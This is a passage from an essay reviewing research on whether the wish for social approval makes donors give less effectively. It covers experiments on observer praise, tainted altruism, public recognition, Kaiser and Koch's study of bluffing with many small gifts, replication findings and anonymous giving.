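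### Could signalling keep these habits alive?

A supporter of the signalling account can accept almost all of these findings and reply that donors have little reason to correct their mistakes while their friends admire the gifts anyway. But a donor who told nobody about her gifts would be just as unlikely to discover a mistake. For the signalling account to add anything, its supporters must show that people earn more regard by keeping their mistaken habits than by dropping them.

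There is some evidence that observers think better of donors who split their gifts. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* found that observers preferred a donor who gave something to every organisation that asked over one who gave to only one of them. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.24 in one study, though the gap was smaller in another. Caviola and Greene asked 394 people to judge three donors. They saw the donor who split her gift as warmer than the one who gave only to the effective charity, and more competent than the one who gave only to a favourite. Caviola and Greene think that donors' concern for results may be the proximate explanation for splitting, while concern for reputation may be part of the ultimate one.

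Berman and colleagues found that observers also judge ineffective giving leniently. When a hypothetical man funded a medical centre's lowest-rated department instead of its highest-rated one, observers' ratings of his decision fell by 1.76 points on a seven-point scale if he was the centre's president, but by only 0.73 if he was a private donor. Donors therefore risk little disapproval by following their own taste, although observers still preferred the effective choice.

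None of this shows that admiration causes the habits. People who think splitting is fair will tend both to split their own gifts and to admire others who do. Most participants also readily accepted the 100-fold figure, which would be odd if their old belief had been winning them admiration, though accepting a number in a survey requires no sacrifice. They were more resistant when information about GiveWell implied that their favourite charity was not among the best. That could reflect concern for their reputation, but also affection for the charity or a wish to feel that their past gifts did some good.

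Researchers could test whether the desire for friends' regard sustains donors' mistaken beliefs by telling one group of donors the facts privately, telling a second group together with their friends, and following both for a year. If donors are wrong only because nobody has told them the facts, both groups should remember them and give about equally well. If regard sustains the mistakes, the first group should drift back towards the charities their friends admire, while the second should change for longer. Friends might also help by reminding each other of the facts, so the test needs a third group that learns them privately and gets regular reminders by email.

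A second test would pay donors for accurate estimates of how much charities differ in effectiveness. If the typical answer stayed near a factor of 1.5 when a good estimate earned $50, then donors really don't know. If it jumped to 20 or 30, many donors must have suspected the truth and had some reason not to think about it. Researchers could then repeat the test with donors who always give anonymously, to see whether that reason depends on having an audience.

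## What observers praise in a donor

Whether wanting to be admired makes people give less effectively depends on what others admire. Psychologists have tested this by asking participants to rate fictional donors. Participants usually give a donor little extra credit for doing more good, but they give more credit when they can see what else the donor could have done.

### Ten times the money or ten times the people

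Larger gifts usually achieve more, since $200 buys about twice as much as $100 from the same charity. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, varied the size and results of a gift separately. In one of his stories, Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a health charity, and her gift cures blindness in either one child or ten children in Ethiopia. Other stories were about hunger, education and disaster relief. Johnson recruited 598 Americans, excluded 65 who failed an attention check, and asked the rest to rate how praiseworthy the gift was from 0 to 10.

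Each tenfold increase in the gift raised praise by 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.61). Helping ten children instead of one raised praise by 0.16 points (−0.12 to 0.44), which was not statistically significant. This rise is twice the coefficient of 0.08 because Johnson coded the two levels of effectiveness as −1 and +1. The intervals overlap, so the experiment leaves open the possibility that observers care about the number of children helped nearly as much as about the size of the gift.

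Johnson also ran three variations. The table shows how much praise rose in each experiment when the donor gave the next larger amount and when the gift helped the larger number of people.

| What participants read about | Next larger gift | More people helped |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's gift of money abroad | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| A stranger's gift of money in America | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| A gift of money abroad by someone known to be generous | 0.25 | 0.28 |
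| A gift of time | 0.09 | 0.34 |

In all four experiments, observers gave more praise to donors who helped more people, and the effect was statistically significant in the last two. Observers therefore probably do reward results, but the reward is small, at a third of a point out of ten for helping many more people.

The third experiment tested Johnson's view that observers treat a sacrifice as evidence of good character. If he is right, the size of a gift should matter less when observers already know the donor's character. Participants read that Rob, a receptionist who earns $31,000, gives away about 30% of his salary, and then judged one of his gifts. The gift's size no longer affected what they thought of his character, and had a smaller effect on their praise. This fits Johnson's explanation, but larger gifts still received more praise, so observers seem to value a sacrifice for some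 other reason too.

Johnson suggests that results matter more for gifts of time than for gifts of money because a volunteer who achieves little looks incompetent, while a donor can leave effectiveness to the charity. *The Sacrifice Halo* (Nemirow, 2022), a Harvard dissertation with eleven studies, found evidence against this. Participants thought that less efficient paid workers were less competent, but did not think so of less efficient volunteers. They also thought more highly of volunteers who worked longer hours, although hours had made no significant difference in Johnson's experiment.

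People also admire gifts of time more than gifts of money that do more good. In another of Johnson's studies, Megan spends a week building houses in Nepal, while Kate gives $1,350, about a week's pay for either of them, to a charity that hires local carpenters. Participants thought Kate's gift helped people in Nepal more, but they praised Megan more.

Rating an invented donor is much easier than choosing a friend. Most participants in these studies are Americans who answer surveys online for pay, and they know only what they read about the donor in a few sentences. They may give weight to a detail simply because the researcher mentioned it. However, they also read exactly how many people a gift helped, which a donor's friends seldom know, so donors probably get even less credit for results in ordinary life.

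### Do people ignore effectiveness when it benefits them?

*An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (Burum, Nowak and Hoffman, 2020) reports five experiments designed to test the game-theoretic argument that people reward only behaviour they can easily observe and agree on. The first two compared how people respond to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families and when helping strangers.

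*Effective duty* (Crampton, 2020) describes a study in which participants received money that they could save, give to a relative, or give to charities or strangers. The researchers sometimes multiplied what participants saved or gave. Participants were keen to save or to help relatives when the multiplier applied, but they gave about the same amount to charities and strangers whatever the multiplier. This is evidence against the idea that people neglect effectiveness because they can't understand it.

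However, a donor who cares about results may also give the same amount whatever the multiplier. Suppose a woman has $10, gives away *g*, and the researchers multiply her gift by *m*. If her satisfaction is log(10 − *g*) + 0.25 log(*mg*), she cares about both what she keeps and what the charity receives. But log(*mg*) equals log *m* + log *g*, so the multiplier adds the same amount to her satisfaction whatever she gives. Her best gift is $2 whether *m* is 1 or 10.

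The comparison with savings is more informative, but people might treat saving and giving differently even if they did not care about their reputation. Money saved is a close substitute for money kept, so someone who can turn $10 today into $20 next month has an obvious reason to save all of it. If she values a dollar for a stranger at a tenth of a dollar for herself, she will still prefer keeping the money to giving it, even if her gift is doubled. The value she places on a dollar for a relative may be somewhere in between. The experiments suggest that people can use information about effectiveness, but they do not separate the effect of social rewards from the effect of caring less about strangers.

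The other three experiments tested what observers reward. In one, an observer saw how much a donor gave and whether the researchers multiplied the donation, then decided how to reward the donor. Observers did not reward effectiveness, even though they had this information. Ignorance of the facts, which Hanson called the main problem with signalling, therefore cannot be the full explanation.

Burum and colleagues also concluded that observers disregard other things that are usually hard to observe, including the amount donated. This seems to conflict with Johnson's finding. Crampton reports the result differently, saying that observers did reward the amount.

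*Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* helps resolve the conflict. In one of its studies, 459 Americans rated people in ten short stories, and the researchers concluded that helping about five times as much had almost no effect on impressions. But in the eight stories that varied money or hours, the more generous person averaged about a third of a point higher on a scale from −2 to +5. Johnson's estimate implies that a gift five times as large adds 0.40 × log₁₀5, or 0.28 points, on a scale from 0 to 10. The two studies therefore found effects of similar size but described them differently.

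Observers probably reward larger gifts, but only slightly. This is evidence against the strict version of the coordination argument, in which they should ignore amounts altogether. It also supports costly signalling less than one might expect, since Johnson's donors gained only about 0.8 points by giving $2,000 instead of $20. Perhaps the gain was small because participants in his first experiment didn't know the donors' incomes, and $2,000 might be a small sacrifice for a rich person.

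A more obvious sacrifice had a larger effect. Some participants read about a doctor who volunteered in poor parts of Rio and shared the hardships there, though this didn't help her patients. Others read about a doctor who lived in luxury when she wasn't working. The first doctor scored 4.17 if she saved 5 lives a year, while the second scored 3.60 if she saved 40.

### Seeing the better alternative

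Nemirow's later studies help explain why donors get so little credit for results. Participants rated non-donors, ineffective donors and effective donors for a moral prize. When they saw one person at a time, they gave credit for donating and for donating generously, but not for donating effectively. They gave effective donors extra credit only when they saw the candidates side by side, and even then effectiveness mattered less than whether someone had donated. Johnson's *Dimensions of Altruism* (2018) similarly found that people took effectiveness into account when they compared an ineffective act that required a large sacrifice with a more effective one that required less.

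One possible explanation is that observers compare a donor with somebody who spent the money on himself, not with somebody who gave it to a better charity. Nemirow asked participants what alternatives the donor had considered. Three times as many mentioned personal spending as mentioned another charity, but only about a quarter mentioned any alternative, so most do not seem to have been making either comparison.

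Observers thought less of donors who had considered a more effective charity and rejected it. Nemirow's last study tested whether this depended on what the observer knew or what the donor knew. Participants' opinion of a donor fell when they learned of a better charity he had never heard of, and fell further when he had known about the better charity and ignored it.

This suggests that better public information could make observers reward results more. Donors also have a reason to avoid information, because a woman who never hears of a better charity keeps more of her friends' esteem than one who reads about it and still gives to her old favourite. Staying ignorant protects her less once her friends know about the better charity.

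Even a small reward for effectiveness might be worth pursuing, because it can take so little from the donor. By Johnson's figures, a donor who increases her gift from $200 to $2,000 gains 0.40 points of praise but has $1,800 less to spend. If she instead gives her $200 to a charity that helps ten times as many people, she gains about 0.16 points and spends only the extra time it takes to find the charity. Concern for her reputation would therefore give her a reason to stay with the less effective charity only if giving to it earned her credit in some other way.

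### Feeling and calculation

Donors seem to earn such credit by showing that they feel for the people they help. Montealegre, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Does maximizing good make people look bad?*, ran seven studies comparing "empathizers", who choose a charity out of empathy for the people it helps, with "deliberators", who consider cost-effectiveness. People thought deliberators were less moral and less desirable as social partners, and accurately predicted that deliberating would hurt a donor's reputation.

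When the researchers drew attention to reputation, people became more likely to give to causes that evoked more empathy but were less cost-effective. This supports the signalling account more directly than the records of real giving, which showed an effect only on how much people gave. Still, being reminded of one's reputation in a study differs from having friends who will hear about the gift. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers expected.

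These results may show only that observers dislike donors who sound cold, not that they object to effective charities. In one story from *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, a donor who was moved by the plight of African children and gave $10 a month scored 3.22, while a donor who felt nothing and gave $50 a month scored 2.58. Both were helping the same cause, so the difference came from how they felt about it. People who gave out of empathy also scored higher on average (3.19) than people who gave to relieve their own distress (1.94).

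If observers object only to coldness, effective donors can protect their reputations by showing that they care. A donor might tell her friends that she cried at a film about trachoma and then spent an evening finding out which charity prevented the most blindness. Researchers could test this by asking observers to rate warm and cold donors who choose effective or ineffective charities. If observers rated the warm, effective donor as highly as the warm, ineffective one, concern for reputation need not make giving less effective.

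Real donors may find this harder than it sounds, because some causes make it much easier to show feeling. A donor to a wish-granting charity can describe a particular child whose wish came true, but a donor who buys bednets usually can't name anyone who would otherwise have died.

### Spreading help around

Newer evidence supports the earlier finding that observers think better of donors who split their gifts. *Distributing Help Enhances Moral Judgment* (Lucheschi and colleagues, 2026) reports seven studies with 1,495 participants. Participants thought it more moral to distribute help than to concentrate it on one recipient, because donors who did so seemed more committed to the cause. The effect appeared in three culturally different populations, so it is probably not limited to Americans.

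A donor sometimes earns more credit for dividing a small gift among many recipients than for giving a larger one to a single recipient. In one of the earlier stories about helpers, a lottery winner receives requests from 12 organisations. American participants rated him 2.89 if he divided $5,000 among all of them and 2.46 if he gave $30,000 to one. A smaller Swedish study found no such difference.

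Splitting a gift could therefore be a way to win approval as well as a rule of thumb for avoiding difficult choices. But the lottery winner who gives to one organisation also turns down 11 requests, and observers may disapprove of the refusals. Most donors who give only to one effective charity do not have to refuse others publicly.

### When a good deed looks self-serving

In 2014 the psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain found that observers may judge a person who does good for selfish reasons more harshly than one who is merely selfish, an effect called tainted altruism.

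*The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated two of the original experiments with 501 Americans who roughly matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. In one, participants read about Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores and wants more customers. He either spends several million dollars on advertising or gives the money to a children's hospital for the publicity. Some participants were also reminded that he could have chosen the other option. Participants rated him from 1 to 9.

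| | Advertising | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.76 | 5.28 |
| Reminder of the other option | 5.58 | 6.56 |

Without the reminder, people rated Mulberry about a point and a half lower when he helped sick children than when he advertised, a large difference by psychologists' usual standards (*d* = 0.84). With the reminder, they rated him higher when he gave to the hospital. As in Nemirow's studies, people judged the same act differently once they thought about the alternative.

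In the second experiment, participants imagined running either a charity or a company and chose between two fundraising firms. One firm charged more and kept a share of what it raised, but could still bring in more money for the organisation. Participants running the charity were willing to give up more money to avoid this firm than those running the company. The researchers excluded 30% of participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question, but ratings of the firm's owner showed the same pattern with everyone included.

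A dislike of people who profit from charity can reduce what a charity achieves. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities. The public protested when it learned that he earned almost $400,000. His company collapsed, and donations to the charities he had worked for fell sharply.

Hafenbrädl explains tainted altruism by suggesting that observers want to reserve praise, trust and status for people who make sacrifices. They estimate how much credit a person deserves and how much he seems to be claiming. If he claims too much, they regard him as a kind of cheat. By default they treat any good deed as a claim to credit, so people with selfish motives should be able to avoid disapproval by making clear that they aren't claiming any.

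He tested this in six experiments with 4,732 adults in the United States and Spain. In the first, Andy volunteers only because he wants a date with Kim, who manages either a homeless shelter or a coffee shop. Observers rated him 4.63 out of 9 if he worked at the shelter and 5.33 if he worked at the coffee shop. When he told Kim his real motive at the interview, the difference disappeared (5.07 and 5.09), although about a third of the change came from a lower rating for Andy at the coffee shop.

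In another experiment, the owner of a beach resort who cares only about profit either cleans up a polluted beach or refurbishes his kitchen and pool. Observers rated him 6.53 if he cleaned the beach and advertised it, 6.98 if he cleaned it quietly, and 7.15 if he refurbished. The last two ratings did not differ significantly. The clean-up helped wildlife and local people equally whether he advertised it or not, and he made the same profit, but observers disliked him seeking credit for it.

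These findings support the idea that people are careful about whom they praise, and help to explain why donors rarely admit that they want praise. They may also explain why Chan and Feldman's participants preferred a charity that kept donors anonymous. If observers penalise people who openly seek credit, the safest way to earn it is to feel real sympathy and act on it. This fits the version of the signalling account in which compassion developed because it won people friends, but does not show that this version is correct.

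### Do observers have good reasons?

Observers may have sensible reasons for preferring empathy to calculation. As Hanson argues, people want friends who will care when they ask for help, and someone who deliberates about whom to help might decide that a friend's problem is minor compared with malaria. A person who gives up her own comfort for strangers also seems more likely to give up a weekend to help a friend move house.

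The survey by Molly Crockett's team supports this defence. People judged impartial helpers differently as leaders and as friends, which would be hard to explain if they simply didn't understand effectiveness.

However, people may exaggerate the danger. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, studied people who are unusually generous to strangers. Most people expect such altruists to be worse partners, but the altruists' actual partners did not report worse relationships. Those partners were similarly altruistic, though, and may have chosen someone who shared their values. A less altruistic person might have been unhappy in the same relationship.

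Observers may also be wrong to treat deliberation as a sign of indifference. A man who spends three evenings comparing malaria charities is making an effort to help people he will never meet. He may be less likely than an empathic donor to comfort a friend who is ill, but more likely to help them find a good surgeon.

Even if observers are right about who makes a better friend, and benefit from choosing warm friends, their judgements can still harm people who would have gained from more effective gifts. The defence is therefore compatible with the signalling account, and it also explains the preference for empathy without the coordination game, since participants in these studies usually rate donors on their own.

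This reason for preferring empathy is much weaker when someone gives away other people's money. Few people choose a medical centre's president as a friend, which may be why observers in Berman and colleagues' study judged his ineffective choice more harshly than a private donor's. If people outside the study judge the same way, professional grantmakers should have more to gain from effective giving than private donors do.

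## How giving changes when others can see it

To test whether donors respond to what observers praise, researchers let some people give in private and others in front of an audience. Most of these experiments measure only how much people give, often because they offer a single charity, so they can't show whether an audience makes giving less effective.

### How much more people give in public

In Karlan and McConnell's field experiment, student volunteers phoned 4,168 former donors to Dwight Hall, the Yale service club, and asked each for $100. The club's newsletter already listed the names of people who gave at least $100, grouped by the size of the gift, but callers had never mentioned this. In the experiment, they told a randomly chosen three quarters of the donors about it. Some heard about the group for gifts of at least $100, some about the group for at least $500, and some about both.

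Among people who heard nothing about the newsletter, 11.0% gave. Mentioning it raised this to 13.7%, and the share who gave at least $100 from 5.7% to 7.5%. The comparison probably understates the effect of being seen, because a student on the phone heard the answers of both groups.

The results for the separate scripts are odd, though. Offering to list people who gave $100 raised the share of people giving at least that much by only 0.5 percentage points. Offering to list people who gave $500 raised the share giving at least $100 by 2.6 points, yet most of those extra gifts were too small to earn the listing. The differences between the scripts could be due to chance. Karlan and McConnell suggest that people may respond to the prospect of recognition instinctively, without working out how to get it. Hearing about $500 may also have made $100 seem modest. Callers knew which script they were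 reading, so they may have tried harder with some donors.

Donors might also want publicity so they can set an example. To test this, Karlan and McConnell gave 94 students $5 in each of three rounds and let them donate any part of it to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The experimenter wrote everyone's name and second-round gift on a blackboard. In some sessions she did this before the third round, when it could still influence the other students, and in others she did it afterwards.

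| Average gift | Names on the board before round 3 | Names on the board after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (private) | $2.17 | $1.41 |
| Round 2 (public) | $2.30 | $1.58 |
| Round 3 (private) | $1.79 | $0.99 |

Students who could influence others gave 72 cents more in the public round, but they had already given 76 cents more in round 1, before the instructions differed. After adjusting for this, Karlan and McConnell found a 13-cent difference that was not statistically significant. Setting an example was probably not the main motive, but there were too few students to rule out an effect of up to about 55 cents.

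People can give more just because a stranger is watching. In *Anonymity, reciprocity, and conformity*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2008) had a solicitor ask people for contributions at a national park in Costa Rica. Some gave in front of the solicitor and others put their money in a sealed envelope. Public contributions were 25% higher. Most people would not expect to see the solicitor again, so those who gave more in public were more likely avoiding embarrassment than trying to make a friend. People still gave 80% as much when no one could see the amount. Overall, Alpizar and colleagues found smaller effects than laboratory experiments had suggested.

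### When being seen matters most

A review of many studies supports the findings that people are more generous when others can see them and that the effect is smaller outside the laboratory. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers on gifts, volunteering, blood donation, voting and games in which people share money. The average correlation between being observable and being generous was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.18). With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations (*d*), which is a small effect. Outside the laboratory, *d* is about 0.15.

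| Kind of study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| In the laboratory | 0.170 |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.077 |
| Choices could affect how others treated the person later | 0.248 |
| Choices could not | 0.119 |
| People chose repeatedly | 0.269 |
| People chose once | 0.106 |
| Observers did nothing but watch | 0.352 |
| Nobody watched, but people had reminders such as pictures of eyes | 0.100 |

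The signalling account would predict two of these results. A good reputation is more useful when other people can reward it later, and repeated choices give people more chances to build one. The effect of observers who only watched is more surprising, since Bradley and colleagues had expected fellow players to have a larger effect. They point out that in one study the observers stood directly behind the participants, which would make most people self-conscious. When they analysed the significant differences together, only the difference between repeated and single choices clearly remained.

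The true effect of visibility also varies widely between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, visibility would make people less generous in roughly one setting in five.

### When recognition reduces giving

*Unobserved Altruism* (Savary and Goldsmith, 2020) reports a series of experiments in which people were sometimes less likely to give a modest amount if they would be publicly recognized for it. Savary and Goldsmith argue that people give partly because donating "makes us feel altruistic" (Goldsmith, in Vanderbilt University, 2019), and that recognition weakens this feeling because donors can no longer be sure whether they gave out of kindness or for the credit.

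Suppose a shop asks a customer for $1, and giving it privately would be worth $1.50 to her in self-respect. If the shop offers to put her name on the wall, she may doubt her motives, so the gift is worth only $0.80 in self-respect. If having her name on the wall is worth $0.10 to her, the total is $0.90 and she refuses, but if it is worth $0.50, the total is $1.30 and she gives. This fits another of Savary and Goldsmith's findings, that the harm from recognition shrinks when its social benefits are valuable enough.

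*When Public Recognition for Charitable Giving Backfires* (Simpson, White and Laran, 2018) links a similar effect to independent self-construal, or thinking of oneself as separate from other people. Chan and Feldman's participants, who preferred a charity that kept donors anonymous, may have had the same worry about their motives.

These findings are evidence that self-image matters and can conflict with social image. However, people who turn down recognition may also be trying not to look like show-offs, which is a concern about social image.

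### Which findings hold up when researchers repeat them

Psychologists and economists who study giving have seldom repeated each other's experiments. *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup* (2026), by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, reviews the existing replications. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that about 60% of replications reached the same conclusion as the original study. Public recognition did not reliably increase giving, and in some studies reduced it.

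Research on costs and efficacy replicated better than research on reputation. People give more when somebody matches their donation, when a charity has lower overhead and when their gift is more likely to push a campaign past its target. *Eight Mechanisms, Seventeen Years Later* (Bekkers, 2024) had described the same tendency in preliminary results. Bekkers had earlier listed reputation among eight main reasons for giving, but he now says that replications indicate it does "not work as we wrote previously".

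"Efficacy" in this research means the donor's sense that a gift makes a difference. A charity can have low overhead or be close to its target while doing little good per dollar, so the findings do not mean that donors respond well to effectiveness.

Lake reports that another finding, that people give more when they see pictures of eyes, does not reliably replicate. Some early experiments found this effect, which suggested that people respond automatically to signs of being watched even when no reputation is at stake. That would have supported the idea that generous feelings developed because they earned praise. In *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people who imagined a pair of eyes watching them became more generous to a charity but not to another participant, and feeling watched did not explain the change.

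The poor replication record weakens the claim that a wish to be admired drives most giving. It is weaker evidence about donors whose friends or colleagues will hear of their gifts, because nobody a donor knows may see their name on a charity's website. These studies also mainly measured whether people give and how much, so they don't show whether an audience makes gifts less effective.

### Bluffing with many small gifts

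Kaiser and Koch tested one way in which being seen might change giving. They asked each donor to decide how much of €100 to keep and how much to divide among up to 49 charities, and charged most donors €1 for each charity they supported. The charities worked on seven topics, such as health, the environment and women's rights. All had a top efficiency rating, and Kaiser and Koch told donors so, which left them little reason to spread their money in case one charity was bad. Kaiser and Koch carried out the decisions of ten randomly chosen donors.

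In an online experiment at the University of Hamburg in 2023, with 585 donors and 132 spectators, some donors decided on their donations in private. Others knew that two spectators would see their last name and the charities they supported, and would grade them on the six-point scale that German schools use. Another group knew that spectators would also see how much they gave to each charity.

The number of charities a donor is seen to support can affect her reputation in two ways. In direct signalling, observers learn about the quality an action expresses, so supporting many charities shows that someone likes to spread her help. In indirect signalling, observers use the action to revise their guess about something else they can't see. For example, they might assume that a woman who supports eight charities gives away a lot of money, and admire her for that. An employee also signals indirectly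 when he stays at his desk until late, writing personal emails, so that his manager will think he gets a lot done.

Kaiser and Koch add this idea to Bénabou and Tirole's model. If *a* is the total a donor gives and *b* is the number of charities, the value of her reputation is

*γ*₁*E*(*α* | *Ω*) + *γ*₂*E*(*β* | *Ω*)

Here *α* is how much she values giving generously, *β* is how much she values supporting many charities, and *Ω* is what observers can see. As in the original model, *E* is observers' best estimate, and each *γ* is how much she wants the corresponding reputation. Suppose *γ*₂ is zero, so she does not care whether observers think she values supporting many charities. If they see only *b* and expect it to rise with *a*, she can still gain by adding charities, because a higher *b* raises their estimate of *α*. If they can also see *a*, they don't need to guess it from *b*.

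| What donors faced | Gave something | Average number of charities |
|---|---|---|
| No fee, private | 86% | 5.82 |
| €1 fee per charity, private | 86% | 3.27 |
| €1 fee, spectators saw the charities | 96% | 3.82 |
| €1 fee, spectators saw the charities and the amounts | 85% | 3.38 |

The fee reduced the average number of charities donors supported by 44%, or 41% after adjusting for differences in age, attitudes and other characteristics. After adjustment, donors supported 21% more charities when spectators saw only which ones they chose than they did in private, and 17% more than when spectators also saw the amounts. Both differences were statistically significant. Without adjustment, they were 17% and 13%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level.

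The number rose mainly because more people gave something. Among those who gave, the average number of charities was about four in all three groups that paid the fee, so the clearest sign of bluffing is the size of the gifts. When spectators saw only the charities, 14% of donors made gifts of less than €3, averaging 3.6 such gifts each. Gifts this small were significantly less common in private and when spectators saw the amounts. Kaiser and Koch chose the €3 limit after seeing the data, and the 14% is only about 22 people, but the pattern fits indirect signalling well. A donor who gives €1 to each of four charities spends as much on fees as on gifts.

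One weakness is that Kaiser and Koch excluded ten donors for inconsistent answers, all from the group whose charities spectators could see. If all ten had given nothing, the share of that group who gave would have been about 90% instead of 96%. They had announced this exclusion rule before the experiment, and report that stricter rules did not change the results.

### Spectators rewarded the bluff

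Bluffing worked because spectators overestimated how closely the number of charities a donor supported was related to the amount donated. The number of charities had a correlation of 0.60 with the amount spectators guessed, but only 0.35 with the actual amount. When spectators could see only the charities, supporting three instead of one raised a donor's grade by almost a full point. This advantage disappeared once Kaiser and Koch controlled for spectators' guesses about the amount.

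When spectators could see the amounts, they gave better grades for larger gifts but not significantly better grades for supporting more charities. Raising a total gift from €10 to €20 improved the grade by 0.66 points, but raising it from €70 to €80 improved it by only 0.09. By these estimates, a donor who had given €10 would need to give about €15 more to improve her grade by almost a full point. If spectators saw only which charities she supported, she could get the same improvement with two extra gifts of €1, which would cost her €4 including fees.

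This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that observers admire people who spread their help. Participants in those studies read how much each donor gave, so they did not have to guess the amount from the number of recipients. Perhaps Kaiser and Koch's spectators gave less credit for spreading because they knew that every extra charity cost another euro in fees. They were also grading actual decisions, while participants in the earlier studies judged short stories.

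Donors' personalities provide some further support for the idea that supporting more charities is a way to look good. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they wanted to be moral and how much they thought their actions showed others that they were. Donors who scored above the median on wanting to be moral gave about €13 more, but did not support significantly more charities. Those who scored above the median on showing it to others supported 25% more charities, but did not give significantly more money.

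### Did the audience make giving less effective?

The donors who bluffed wasted money on fees, but the audience did not clearly reduce what charities received. The average donation was €40.22 in private, €44.64 when spectators saw the charities and €45.23 when they also saw the amounts, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The spectators were strangers on the internet, so donors may not have cared enough about their opinion to give more.

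Most of the waste would also have happened without an audience. Since all the charities had top ratings, a donor could have avoided every fee but one by giving to a single charity. Including people who gave nothing, avoidable fees averaged €2.41 per person in private and €2.86 when spectators saw the charities, a difference of about 45 cents.

Donors' stated reasons help explain the waste in private giving. Those who strongly agreed that people should spread donations so that no charity misses out supported well over twice as many charities as those who strongly disagreed. Whether donors agreed that spreading reduces the risk of an inefficient gift made no significant difference to the number they supported.

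Kaiser and Koch also checked whether an audience changed which causes people supported. They made 21 comparisons of how donors divided money among the seven topics, and only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Donors with an audience were no more likely to support topics they considered unimportant. This counts against the idea that people abandon the causes they care about when others are watching, at least when the observers are anonymous graders. The study can't show whether an audience draws money away from effective charities, because all 49 charities in it had top ratings.

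### Showing which charities are good

*Give less but give smart* (Butera and Horn, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people received news about charities' quality, either privately or with an audience that learned it too, and decided how much to donate.

Good news about a charity can raise or lower gifts to it. Suppose a woman planned to give $10 to a charity and learns that it does twice as much good per dollar as she had thought. She might give more because each dollar now does more good. But she could also cut her gift to $7 and still do 40% more good than she had planned. If other people know the charity's quality, they may admire her for choosing well even though she gave less.

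About a third of the people in the experiment (34%) seem to have reasoned like this. When the news was public, they gave less if they could show that the charity was good. They also cared more about social recognition than the others did. When the news was private, better news always led to larger gifts, and bad news had no effect.

A donor who gives less because a charity is twice as effective still does at least as much good as she originally planned, unless she cuts her $10 gift by more than half, though she would do more good by keeping it at $10. The result also suggests that at least some image-conscious donors expect effectiveness to earn them credit. As Kaiser and Koch point out, Butera and Horn did not examine how spectators judged the donors, so their study does not show whether this expectation is correct. Johnson's and Nemirow's findings suggest that observers would give little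 credit for effectiveness unless they could compare the charity with a worse one.

Butera and Horn (2013) note in *Good News, Bad News, and Social Image*, an earlier version of the paper, that quality and quantity could also reinforce each other. If observers most admired large gifts to good charities, publicity about quality would encourage donors both to give more and to choose better charities. A charity evaluator that wanted this might publish how much good each gift did in total, such as the number of operations it paid for, instead of just giving the charity a high rating. A donor who cut her gift from $10 to $7 would then see her published result fall by 30%.

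### What visibility has to reveal

Kaiser and Koch's donors wasted money for the sake of their reputation when spectators took a cheap, visible act as evidence of an expensive one. Wristbands, car stickers and social media posts can have the same effect, because they show which charities someone supports but not how much they give. Showing the amounts removes the reason to bluff. It may also put off people who would otherwise make a token gift, since 96% of donors gave something when spectators saw only the charities, but 85% did when spectators saw the amounts too.

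However, fees are a small part of the problem. Kaiser and Koch cite figures showing that 160 million American donors support an average of 4.3 charities each per year, and that processing a donation costs between $0.20 and $3.60. If donors give to each charity once a year, switching to a single charity each would save at most $1.9 billion in total. That is less than 0.5% of what living Americans gave in 2025, and much less than donors could gain by moving their money to charities that do twice as much good.

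Showing how much people give would do little to encourage them to switch to more effective charities. People who see that one man gave €80 to a guide-dog school and another gave €40 to trachoma surgery may just admire the larger gift. And if an audience admires empathy, as the study by Montealegre and colleagues suggests, it can pull donors away from effective charities even when it knows how much they gave.

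## Anonymous donors and donors who choose by results

Some donors give anonymously, and others choose charities by comparing results. Both groups seem to contradict the signalling account, because an anonymous gift should earn the donor no admiration and observers give little credit for effectiveness. Defenders of the account reply that other people often find out about anonymous gifts, and that donors who compare charities have friends who admire them for it.

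### Which gifts donors hide

*More than just your name* (Chapman, Valenzuela and Vohs, 2024) reports a pilot study of GoFundMe in which 71% of donors gave publicly and the other 29% hid their names. *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting* (Raihani, 2014) found a much smaller share of anonymous gifts on BMyCharity, a British fundraising website, where only 175 of 3,816 gifts by individuals and families (4.6%) were anonymous.

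BMyCharity let donors hide their names but always displayed the amount. Raihani compared each gift with the others to the same appeal, counting roughly the bottom quarter as low and the top quarter as high. Donors were more likely to hide their names when their gifts were low or high.

Embarrassment can explain the small anonymous gifts. Someone who can spare only £5 may give anonymously on a page full of £20 gifts in order to help without looking mean. That donor cares about social image, so these gifts are not evidence against the signalling account.

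Large anonymous gifts are more surprising, because a donor who wants admiration should most want her name on her largest gifts. Raihani suggests that generous donors fear resentment. In laboratory games where players pay into a shared fund, some players exclude or punish the biggest contributors, even though everyone gains from their money. A £200 gift might make other people's £20 gifts look mean, or seem like a display of wealth. A donor who stays anonymous for this reason still cares what others think, but she is trying to avoid disapproval rather than win praise.

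However, Raihani had no direct information about donors' motives. Some large anonymous gifts may come from parents who expect the fundraiser to guess who gave, or from people who don't want other charities to ask them for money. Since so few donors hid their names, most of those who made large gifts probably gave their names, like the men who competed on the marathon pages.

### Why people admire anonymous donors

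The 12th-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides ranked gifts to the poor higher when neither the giver nor the recipient knew who the other was than when both did. In *Maimonides’ Ladder*, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues tested whether ordinary people agree by asking 358 Americans to rate four men who each gave $50 to a family of hurricane victims.

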